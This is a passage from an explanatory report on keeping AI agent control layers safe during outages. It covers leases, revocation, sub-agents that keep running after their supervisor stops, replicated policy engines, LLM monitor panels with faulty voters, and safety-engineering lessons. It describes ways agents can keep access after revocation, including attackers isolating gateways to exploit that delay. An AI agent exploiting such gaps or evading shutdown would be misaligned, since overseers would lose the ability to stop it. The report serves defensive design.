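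A longer lease keeps agents working through more outages, but it also lets a revoked agent keep its access for longer. The DynamoDB fault of October 2025 lasted almost three hours. Of the leases in the table, only the 24-hour one would have kept agents working throughout, and few companies would want a revoked payment agent to keep its access for a day. A lease short enough to contain a bad agent can therefore cover restarts and minor faults, but not a major outage. Lease length can vary with the stakes. For example, an agent that searches documents could have a one-hour lease, and one that pays suppliers a five-minute lease.

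Leases also help with the half-finished work that makes fail-closed rules dangerous. While the control layer is working, an agent with a 15-minute lease always has at least 10 minutes left. If moving an online shop's ten servers to a new database takes eight minutes, the agent can start at any time and be sure of finishing before the lease expires. For a longer job, it would have to request a longer lease before starting.

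### When leases run out together

After a long outage, every agent needs a new lease at once. In the example, 30,000 requests would arrive at a control layer that normally handles 100 a second.

This happened inside AWS during the October 2025 outage. EC2's management system keeps a lease on each physical machine, which it maintains by checking the machine's state every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually timed out. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before finishing, and the system queued more attempts behind them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and every machine had a lease again by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

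Virtual servers kept running during those three hours because these leases governed only changes to the servers. An agent's lease governs its work, so a similar collapse would leave agents idle. The control layer can reduce this risk by admitting renewals at a rate it can handle and having agents wait a random interval before retrying.

An agent whose permission expires also needs a way to reach a safe state without the control layer. Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, runs on clusters of machines whose credentials need regular refreshing. During the outage some credentials expired, and Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines. It couldn't launch new ones, so the affected clusters became unavailable. AWS finished restoring them more than 25 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's addresses.

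### Agents that fall silent

Leases determine when an agent should stop, and heartbeats show the control layer whether it is still running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting agent state, marks an agent as unreachable if nothing arrives for 2.5 heartbeat intervals, which allows for one lost message and some network delay. An agent that is stuck or controlled by an attacker may keep sending heartbeats, so the protocol relies on other components to detect those cases.

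A coordinator can't tell from a missing heartbeat whether an agent has crashed or only lost its connection. This is a problem for AWS's guidance, which recommends that agents finish their work during an outage but also that the coordinator reassign the work of agents that stop responding. If agents send one heartbeat a minute, the coordinator would reassign an unresponsive payment agent's invoice to another agent after two and a half minutes. The first agent might still have more than 12 minutes left on its lease, so both could pay the invoice.

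Gray and Cheriton's server avoids this kind of conflict by waiting for the unreachable holder's lease to expire. A coordinator could do the same, but payment might then be delayed by 15 minutes. If the bank can recognise repeated requests, the agents can instead attach the same identifier to both payments, and the bank will carry out only one.

*HearthNet* (2026) combines heartbeats and leases in a system of agents for smart homes. The main agent treats another agent as unresponsive after two intervals without a heartbeat, then checks a log to see which of that agent's tasks are complete. It reissues an unfinished task only if another agent can do it and can get a new lease under the current rules. If the original agent restarts and presents an expired lease, the main agent rejects the lease.

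### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

An agent can often start other agents and give them parts of its task. If somebody stops the supervising agent, its sub-agents may keep running with nobody watching them or responsible for them, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. The report recommends that agents pass any shutdown on to their sub-agents and have a limited lifespan, and that the platform cap how many agents can run at once and how many resources they can use.

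A supervisor can pass on a shutdown only if it can send the message. If it has crashed, its sub-agents don't receive the message, and their time limit has to stop them. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) assigns the job to a separate shutdown controller, which uses records of who started what to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents must not be able to edit those records. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well. A stopped agent may also have left saved instructions or changed settings that continue to affect other programs.

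A sub-agent's lease must not outlast its supervisor's. Suppose each agent can give its sub-agents a fresh 15-minute lease, and someone revokes the supervisor just after it renews its own. The supervisor could start a sub-agent near the end of its 15 minutes, and that sub-agent could do the same. With three levels of sub-agents, the last would stop almost an hour after the revocation. If every sub-agent's lease ended no later than its supervisor's, they would all stop within 15 minutes.

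Caps on sub-agents limit the damage during an outage. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running agents on small language models, allows three levels of sub-agents by default and at most five running in parallel. If a cap of five covers all sub-agents, the group stays small, but if it applies to each parent, three levels would allow 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents under one supervisor.

### Letting reversible actions proceed

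A company can also decide which actions may continue during an outage. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, while people review those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or are unfamiliar. They propose this so that reviewers aren't overwhelmed, but it also suits an outage. For agents that process invoices, the division might look like this:

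| Action | How someone could reverse it | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Correct the match | Continue |
| Draft a payment | Delete the draft | Continue |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Restore the old details, unless money has already gone to the new account | Wait |
| Send the payment | Ask the recipient to return it | Wait |

Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that has made a commitment to another, or sent it data, can't reverse that on its own and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts. Sending an email is therefore one of the actions that should wait until the outage ends, even though it looks minor beside a payment.

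The gateway has to sort actions without the failed check, so it needs a short list of permitted actions prepared in advance. Any action not on the list should wait, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Like Tallam's approval rules, the list should define actions by what they can do and not only by name.

Reversing an action also takes somebody's time. A clerk can fix one wrongly relabeled invoice in a minute, but if 30,000 agents each make a few such mistakes during an outage, correcting them could take months. A limit on the number of actions would keep the repair work manageable.

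### Out-of-date rules

An agent that continues through an outage may be following rules that people have since changed. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested agents after a policy change, with 240 runs for each method. Agents that used a saved copy of the old policy broke the current one in 120 runs and carried out none of the 120 actions it authorised. Agents that reread the policy before deciding broke it once and carried out all 120 authorised actions. Because the experiment was about policy changes, it doesn't measure how often a saved copy would be out of date. For example, a payment limit that changes twice a year would rarely change during a ten-minute outage.

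Agents should also reread the policy when the outage ends. Actions they prepared under the old rules may no longer be right, so releasing everything in the queue would reinstate the old policy.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to reject old permissions. Each permission carries the number of the epoch, or period, in which the control layer issued it. When something important changes, such as the model behind an agent, the number goes up and the local gateway rejects permissions from the earlier epoch. In the test, the gateway rejected a permission from epoch 1 after the system had moved to epoch 2. This works only if the gateway has received the new epoch number. If the outage cuts it off first, it will keep accepting permissions from the old epoch until the lease expires.

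An attacker who has stolen an agent's credentials could exploit that delay by cutting the gateway off so that it never receives notice that the credentials have been revoked. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) guards against this at its strictest security levels by rejecting every request when it can't reach the revocation service. A lease limits how long the attack can last, but 15 minutes is long enough to send a payment. This is a strong reason to make irreversible actions wait, even when an agent's lease is still valid.

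### Wrong clocks

Leases depend on clocks, and Gray and Cheriton showed that two kinds of clock error are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease that the server has already counted as expired. The opposite errors only make leases end early, which causes extra requests.

A fast clock in the control layer could make it reassign an invoice too soon, and a slow clock at the gateway would let a revoked agent continue for too long. If the control layer sends each lease as a duration, such as 15 minutes, the clocks don't have to show the same time, but they do have to run at nearly the right speed. A clock that runs 1% slow adds about nine seconds to a 15-minute lease, so a half-minute margin would cover it. An agent must not be able to change the clock that measures its own lease.

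*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) notes that even with a correct clock, an agent can miss a revocation made after it last checked its permission, so the service that carries out the action has to check again at that point. Even then, an action that starts just before the deadline can finish just after it. The paper's experiments didn't include an outage of the service that issues permissions.

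### Stop orders that cannot arrive

The most serious objection to letting agents continue is that an outage may also disable the stop command. People could then see an agent doing harm and have no way to stop it.

Because a lease ends unless it is renewed, the people in charge can be sure that every agent will lose its access within 15 minutes, even if a stop command can't reach it, provided the gateway is enforcing the leases. That guarantee covers only permissions that expire. AWS lets customers use long-term access keys indefinitely in a region that is cut off, which is convenient during an outage but would leave a harmful agent with access until the outage ended. AWS recommends temporary credentials for people who sign in.

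Fifteen minutes can still be too long. At the average pace of Anthropic's agents, an agent would take about 11 actions in that time. If each were a payment at the $20,000 limit in the invoice example, the total would be $220,000. Holding payments during an outage would reduce that to zero, and a reserved budget could cap it at $5,000.

A company can also give the stop command its own route, with separate credentials and a direct connection to the gateway. If the main control layer fails, people can still close the gateway by hand.

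No lease or stop command can recall a request that the agent has already submitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that revoking an agent's credentials prevents it from trying again but doesn't cancel the original request or show whether it went through. If the request was a payment, somebody has to ask the bank whether it was made.

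## The case for spreading control over several parts

Leases limit what agents can do while the control layer is down. Spreading control over several parts is meant to keep the whole layer from going down at once. Many companies are centralizing control instead, for good reasons.

### Why organisations centralise

A company with one control layer can write a rule once and apply it to every agent. It has one record of its agents, their owners and their permissions, and one log to search after an incident. It can also revoke a stolen credential with a single command. Without a central layer, someone has to find every system that accepts the credential and may miss one.

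Charlotte Dunlap of the research firm GlobalData describes in Verdict, a business technology site, how companies are struggling to manage hundreds or thousands of agents that different teams built on different platforms. She says most of these companies can't see which agents they have, what the agents are for or what they are allowed to do.

In 2026, vendors disagree about where the central layer belongs. IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow offer a layer that sits above all platforms and governs agents regardless of who built them. Microsoft and Oracle keep governance inside their own platforms.

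If a company runs agents on both Microsoft's and Oracle's platforms, and each platform has its own controls, a fault in Microsoft's controls doesn't affect the agents on Oracle's platform. But the company has to write its policy twice and revoke permissions in two places, and each platform's control layer is still a single point of failure for the agents under it.

Designers can remove that single point by running several copies of the decision-making component, putting enforcement next to each agent, or dividing the agents among separate control layers.

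### How many copies a decision needs

A company can store its agents' permissions on several servers so that it can still check and revoke them when up to f servers fail. The number of servers it needs depends on how they fail.

Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, derives the number for copies that fail only by crashing. The group has to be able to act without hearing from f copies, because those may have crashed. But the silent copies may only be slow, and f of the copies that did respond may crash later. At least f + 1 copies must therefore record each decision, so that one working copy still knows about it. Adding the f copies that may be silent gives the size of the group:

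n = (f + 1) + f = 2f + 1

To survive one crash, the company needs three copies, A, B and C, and two of them must record each decision. Suppose a manager revokes the payment agent's permission, and A and B record this while C is slow. If A then crashes, B still has the revocation. Every later decision needs two copies, so B has to take part, and C gets the records it missed. With only two copies, one crash would stop everything if the company waited for both to record each decision, and could erase the revocation if it waited for only one.

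A copy can also give wrong answers, because of a bug or because an attacker controls it. Computer scientists call such faults *Byzantine*, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, they can do so only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare what they heard. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second tells him the order was "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first should attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, attacking would split the loyal lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives the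 same messages in both cases, so he can't tell who the traitor is.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, arrive at the same bound for signed messages on a network that can delay them. The group must act after n − f replies, since f copies may never answer. The silent copies may be honest but slow, so f of the replies may be false. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which have to outnumber the false ones:

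n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1

The company needs four copies to tolerate a false one. With four, it can act after three replies, at least two of which are honest. With only three, it would have to act after two replies, and if one were honest and the other false, it could not tell which to trust.

In Castro and Liskov's algorithm, one copy, the primary, numbers each request and passes it to the others. The copies then exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they have the same request under the same number, so a faulty primary can't make them process requests in different orders. Each copy handles the requests in sequence and replies. A payment gateway using this system would accept an answer once two copies gave the same one, because at most one copy can be faulty. If the primary seems to have failed, another copy takes over.

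Handling requests in sequence is especially useful for revocation, because a copy that missed the revocation of the payment agent has to apply it before answering any later request. Castro and Liskov tested the algorithm on a file server, which ran 3% slower than an ordinary server without copies.

The table compares the two designs. Its last column assumes that each copy is available 99.9% of the time and that the copies crash independently.

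| Fault to survive | Copies needed | With f = 1 | Copies that must respond | With f = 2 | Downtime a year with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2f + 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | About 1.6 minutes |
| Arbitrary wrong answers | 3f + 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | About 3.2 minutes |

Both groups are down for far less time than the 8.8 hours of a single copy. The group of four is down longer than the other because two crashes at once stop either group, and four copies have more pairs that can crash together.

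Replication doesn't correct a bad rule. If somebody mistypes the payment limit as $200,000, all four copies will agree on it. The bounds hold only while no more than f copies are faulty, so they depend on copies failing independently. More copies can also make secrets easier to steal. Castro and Liskov point out that one faulty copy can leak what it holds, which in a control layer may include credentials.

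### When the network splits

Healthy copies can also lose contact with one another. Suppose A, B and C are in different data centres, and a damaged cable cuts off C and 10,000 agents from A and B. A and B still form a *quorum*, a set of copies whose agreement is enough for a decision, so the agents still connected to them keep working.

C can't form a quorum by itself. If it doesn't decide, its 10,000 agents stop. If it decides using the data it already has, it may approve a payment by an agent whose permission A and B revoked a minute earlier. Better software can't remove this choice, because news of the revocation can't reach C. Computer scientists call this trade-off the CAP theorem, for consistency, availability and partition (a split in the network).

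Castro and Liskov's algorithm keeps its answers consistent however late messages arrive, but it guarantees an answer only if delays don't keep growing indefinitely. They note that an algorithm without any such condition would solve a problem that earlier work had proved unsolvable.

AWS made the opposite choice for its permission service. A region that loses contact with Virginia keeps using its local copy to authorise requests. C could also approve searches and refuse payments, as in any other outage. If the permissions are leases, C's mistakes end when the leases expire.

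Adding a fourth copy can make a split worse. If three of the four must agree, a fault that separates them into two pairs stops the agents on both sides.

### Enforcement beside each agent

A company can extend AWS's use of local copies by putting a small enforcement program, with its own copy of the rules, on each machine that runs agents. The central service then only has to write and publish the rules.

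If one of these programs crashes, only the agents on its machine lose their checks. With 30,000 agents on 300 machines, that would be about 100 agents.

Spreading control makes revocation slower and less certain, because an order to revoke a permission has to reach up to 300 places. The enforcement program also runs on the same machine as the agents it controls, so it has to run where they can't tamper with it, as Son's gateway does in the operating system's kernel.

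### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for websites, enforces rules locally in data centres in hundreds of cities. Its machines there apply each customer's security settings to the requests that pass through them. This isn't a control layer for AI agents, because the requests come from browsers and ordinary programs as well as bots, but the arrangement is the same.

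On 18 November 2025, these machines failed together. According to Cloudflare (2025), the cause was a file used by Bot Management, a module that scores each request by how likely it is to be automated. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, which gave the query access to a second set of tables. The query began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 entries to more than the module's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software could not handle the error and crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

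The same file that crashed the newer version left the older one running but caused it to give every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

The fault was also hard to recognise. Engineers had updated only part of the database, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24. By 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

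Cloudflare had spread enforcement over a huge number of machines, but they all received the same file from the same source within seconds. The channel that delivered the file was a single point of failure. Adding machines would not have helped, because they would have received the file too.

Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that the company already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers. It didn't do this for changes to configuration (the settings and data that the software reads), which could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December, another configuration change took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

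### Cells and staged release

In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported that the repairs were complete. A new tool, Snapstone, releases a configuration change gradually, monitors the machines that receive it and reverses the change if they show problems. If a machine receives a file it can't read, it keeps the last good one. If it has no good file, the bot module lets traffic through. Letting traffic through suits a website, but a payment gateway with no readable rules should refuse to pay.

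Cloudflare estimates that under these procedures the November fault would have affected only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

Cloudflare has also begun dividing services into independent copies, often called *cells*, for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, has several cells, one of which handles only customers who don't pay. Changes go to that cell first and reach the most critical customers more slowly.

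A cell in an agent control layer would have its own policy engine, monitor and enforcement points, and a fixed group of agents. Suppose a company divides 30,000 agents among ten cells. It could send a new rules file to 300 agents in one cell, then to the rest of that cell, and then to the other nine cells one at a time. A file that crashed the policy engine would stop 300 agents instead of 30,000, if somebody noticed before the next stage.

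A rule that is too permissive is harder to notice. A payment limit with an extra zero produces fewer refusals, so the release looks healthy at every stage. To catch the error, the company would have to submit test actions that the rules ought to refuse, such as a dummy payment of $150,000, and halt the release if one got through. Starting the release with agents that only search documents risks the least harm, but those agents would never trigger a faulty payment rule.

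Staged release also delays urgent changes. If each of ten cells waits ten minutes after the one before, a revocation reaches the last cell after an hour and a half. Revocations therefore need a fast channel, the kind that failed at Cloudflare. The company running the agents could make its channel safer by restricting what it carries. A message that can only withdraw permissions from named agents can't raise a payment limit or deliver an oversized file. It could still stop healthy agents by mistake, so the company might also cap how many agents one message can affect.

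If all ten cells get their permissions from one identity service, or their updates from one release tool, that service or tool is still a single point of failure. Until a change reaches every cell, two agents that submit identical invoices may also get different answers.

### Groups of language models as voters

Copies of a policy engine apply the same written rules, but a monitor that uses a language model has to make a judgement. Several researchers have tested whether a group of models can reach good answers when some members are faulty. They mostly used exam questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether such a group could check an agent's actions.

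In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have one group of agents answer a question and a second group score the answers. They combine the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which a few extreme scores can't move far. The system scored 71% on 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, against 64% and 50% for two rival systems in which agents vote on a leader's answer. Jo and Park didn't run the rival systems for this comparison, but assumed that the leader always proposed an answer only just good enough to win the vote, which is unfavourable to the rivals.

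They also tested one question by adding dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the honest agents' answers. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad answer with seven, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. Reaching a decision took about 221 seconds, which is far too long for a check on every action.

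Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report success with six of seven agents faulty, well beyond the classical limit of one-third. They tested ten selected questions from school mathematics and ten from a safety task. When all the agents could talk to each other, the group answered nine of the mathematics questions and eight of the safety questions correctly.

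The initial answers suggest that the faulty agents were right more often than an attacker would be. In the mathematics test, 44 of the seven agents' 70 first answers were correct (63%). The one honest agent can account for at most ten of those, so the six faulty agents must have given at least 34 correct answers out of 60.

In a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through a central agent, the group got nine of the ten safety questions right with the honest agent at the centre, but only one right with a faulty agent there. On mathematics, it got nine right with the honest agent at the centre and eight with a faulty one. Agents may depend less on the centre for mathematics because they can often check arithmetic for themselves.

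Zheng and colleagues then weighted each answer by the agent's confidence. In one version, the agents report how confident they are. In another, a detector trained on correct and incorrect answers reads the model's internal state. The detector version chose the right answer every time, even with six faulty agents. The classical bounds assume that honest copies can't identify a false message from its content, so a detector that recognises wrong answers makes the problem much easier, but it requires access to every model's internal state.

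Self-reported confidence is easy to fake. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested Zheng and colleagues' method on groups made up of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards some of the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer. The ranges below cover three network shapes.

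| Task | Zheng and colleagues' method | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 35–43% correct | 79–80% correct |
| 30 common-sense questions | 17–27% correct | 73–83% correct |

The strong agents had answered about 80% of both sets correctly before any discussion. Lee and colleagues' method therefore preserved that accuracy, while a single overconfident agent made the other method fail.

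In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents can agree when there is no correct answer to find. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. With no faulty agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen. Merely warning the larger model that traitors might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

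Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer still, mostly because groups ran out of time; the groups seldom settled on a bad number. In a control layer, a group that runs out of time produces no decision, so the gateway has to fall back on its rule for a check that can't be completed.

When no agents are faulty, ordinary software could solve the game in one round by having every agent send its number and adopt the lowest. This suggests that language models in a control layer should supply judgements and conventional code should collect and count them.

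### The objection from determinism

Counting the judgements is a further problem because language models may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The classical algorithms require copies to be *deterministic*, meaning that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Castro and Liskov state this condition, as does Liskov in a separate work.

Suppose a company uses four language-model monitors, one of them faulty, and follows Castro and Liskov's rule that two matching replies are enough. If the three working monitors were deterministic copies, they would always agree, and a wrong answer from the faulty one would never get a second vote. But language models may disagree about a borderline payment, so one working monitor may approve it while the other two refuse it. If the faulty monitor also approves it, each answer has two votes, and the outcome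 depends on which pair replies first.

*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. In its example, two agents notice that a database is running out of disk space. One proposes deleting a temporary directory and the other proposes clearing a cache. Both actions may be safe, but an algorithm that compares outputs would treat the difference as a fault.

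Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* remarks, in discussing future work, that it is hard to get consistent outputs from non-deterministic models. It does not prove that groups of language-model agents need new methods of verification that no classical algorithm provides, although *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says it does. The survey makes a stronger point about f, the maximum number of faulty agents, which the classical bounds treat as fixed. If one compromised agent can infect others through its messages, the number of faulty agents may exceed f while the system is running.

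The objection doesn't apply to a policy engine that compares payments with written limits. Such an engine can be deterministic, so a company can replicate it with the classical algorithms. For a language-model monitor, the company could run the model once and have the copies store its verdict. The verdict would then survive a crash, but it would still be the judgement of a single model.

If several monitor models vote on a payment, the company can decide in advance how to treat a split. Requiring three approvals out of four turns an even split into a refusal, so a faulty monitor can't get a payment through unless two working ones also approve it. This rule also causes more wrongful refusals, because if a faulty monitor always refuses, one mistaken refusal by a working monitor is enough to block a legitimate payment.

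*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's wrong answers as crashes, on the grounds that they are not malicious, and so uses 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f faults. But a mistaken agent still votes, unlike a crashed one. In a group of three, two correct agents can outvote a mistaken one if all three reply and the correct ones agree. If one correct agent is slow, the vote is tied at one each. The smaller group therefore works only if a trusted component can wait for every vote, and that component becomes a single point of failure.

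He and Yu propose replacing the comparison of outputs with a vote by several independent verifiers on whether a proposed action is acceptable under the request, the evidence and the rules. The action would go ahead if enough verifiers approved, so two different ways of freeing disk space could both pass. They present this as a framework and report no experiments. It would be most straightforward with verifiers that apply fixed rules. If the verifiers are language models, honest ones may disagree, and the company again has to decide how to interpret a split vote.

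## The case that a failing control can do more harm than none

Leases, cells and panels of verifiers all add parts to the control layer, and every part can fail. People who want fewer and simpler controls cite this, and also make the stronger claim that a failing control can leave an organisation worse off than no control at all. It can take down the system it governs, fail silently while people rely on it, or act wrongly using powers that the agents don't have. People may also give agents more freedom because the control exists. The theory behind these four routes to harm comes mostly from work on nuclear plants, spacecraft and factories.

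### Taking down the system it protects

In October 1966, fuel partly melted in Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, because of a part its designers had added in case of a meltdown (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). Liquid sodium cooled the fuel by flowing up through the core from the bottom of the reactor vessel. Late in the design work, someone worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers added cone-shaped flow guides to spread out any molten fuel, and covered them with six thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

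Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the core, where they blocked the flow to some of the fuel. (The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentions only one loose plate.) Two fuel elements overheated and partly melted. The reactor didn't restart for three years and nine months.

The operators had seen signs of trouble. In June, sodium was leaving one fuel element at a temperature 20–25% above the others, and by August the gap was 40–47%. Workers suspected faulty thermometers, so they moved four fuel elements to test this and started the reactor again.

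The Fermi 1 accident is weaker evidence for removing safety devices than it first appears. Radiation monitors detected the damage and automatically closed the ventilation dampers, the operators shut the reactor down, and the regulator reports no abnormal release. The plant's owners later removed the flow guides because they had decided the guides served no useful safety function. But they also installed new flow guards at the inlets of many fuel elements, according to a safety committee's letter on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website. Lochbaum's main criticism is that nobody reviewing the original design asked what would happen if a liner broke loose.

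In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argues that two properties make some accidents inevitable, even if they are rare. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not understand at first. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that processes run fast, nobody can pause them, and a failed part is hard to isolate. A safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. In one of Perrow's examples, a short circuit in a testing device drained the power of a Ranger space probe before it reached the Moon. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, likewise argue that the effects of safety devices don't simply add up, because each new device interacts with the rest of the plant.

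Perrow's description fits a check that every agent has to wait for. The check is tightly coupled to the agents' work, and it can interact with other parts in unexpected ways, as when the Kubernetes webhook rejects its own replacement. Designers can address this by removing the check or by loosening the coupling, as a lease does.

Adding backups can also make a system less safe. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He illustrates one reason with jet engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them all, which engineers call a common-mode error.

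Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines too. Suppose also that the aircraft can fly on any one engine, and that each engine fails on 1% of flights, which is far too high but makes the arithmetic easy. With one engine, the aircraft crashes on 1% of flights. With two, it crashes on about 0.8%, because the second engine keeps it flying after the less violent failures. With three, it crashes on about 1.2%, because the third engine could also destroy the others, and two engines were already enough to survive nearly all the less violent failures. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

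The result depends heavily on 40% of failures being catastrophic. If only 5% were, three engines would be far safer than one. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agree that spare parts rarely fail independently, but say that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail. The benefit of redundancy in a control layer depends largely on how often the redundant controls fail together, which researchers have measured.

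### Failing while people rely on it

Organisations often expect a person to notice when an automatic control stops working. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why that person will probably miss it. Experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Operators also stop paying close attention to an automatic system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

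A person also can't check a computer's decisions as fast as the computer makes them. Anthropic's research agents make about 1.3 million decisions an hour. If the monitor failed and people took over, spending one minute on each decision, the company would need more than 20,000 reviewers working at once. Those reviewers would start without knowing what the agents had been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state.

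She advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A fail-closed check fails obviously when it crashes, because work stops. A monitor that gradually gets worse at recognising fraud doesn't, and a design that hides small faults to keep the service running can make the decline harder to see.

Adding more people may not help much, because people do less when they believe that others will do the job. Sagan calls this "social shirking". Machines don't have this problem, since a pump runs the same way whether or not it has a backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 reviewers apparently missed switches that had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason.

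How much shirking matters depends on how far each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's model, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. It also tries milder assumptions, in which each additional guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table applies these three assumptions to people who review the same payment and gives the chance that at least one of them catches an error, if they miss errors independently.

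| Reviewers | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second reviewer helps in every version, but the assumptions lead to opposite advice about adding more. Bunn notes that nobody had published data showing which assumptions were right. He finds Sagan's version implausible because six guards would be useless under it, yet many sites employ large numbers of guards. Sagan offered a warning and didn't recommend against hiring guards.

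### Acting wrongly with more authority than an agent

A control needs powers that the agents lack. The payment agent in the earlier example can spend at most $20,000 on an invoice, but the policy engine sets the limit for every agent, the identity service can issue credentials to any of them, and the stop command can halt them all. A fault in one of these parts can therefore do more damage than the worst fault in a single agent.

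Perrow describes a false alarm at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attacks. A device there continuously sent test messages to command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The messages were formatted like real attack warnings but listed zero missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and then apparently to other numbers, and American bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later.

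Both times, NORAD's staff recognised the alarm as false within three minutes, because independent satellite and radar sensors had detected no missiles. A routine test had caused the alarm, so NORAD changed the format of the test messages and added monitors that showed what the device was actually sending.

This argument also applies to the dummy payments used to test a company's rules. If the rules have failed, a dummy payment goes through like any other, so it should go to an account the company owns.

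A person can also misuse a control's authority. Sagan worries that a larger guard force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, a force of ten has almost a 10% chance of including at least one. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument. In an earlier version of the paper, hiring guards improved security at first, but the organisation couldn't supervise all the newcomers, so infiltration rose and managers responded by hiring still more guards. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanism could produce this pattern, but the mechanism is built into its rules, so it can't show that real guard forces behave this way.

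Bunn replies that a larger force can also protect itself better. It has enough people to require two for every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. The same applies to administrators of a control layer. Ten people who can each raise the payment limit alone are more dangerous than two. But if each of the ten needs a colleague's approval, they may be safer than two who can act alone.

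### Giving agents more freedom

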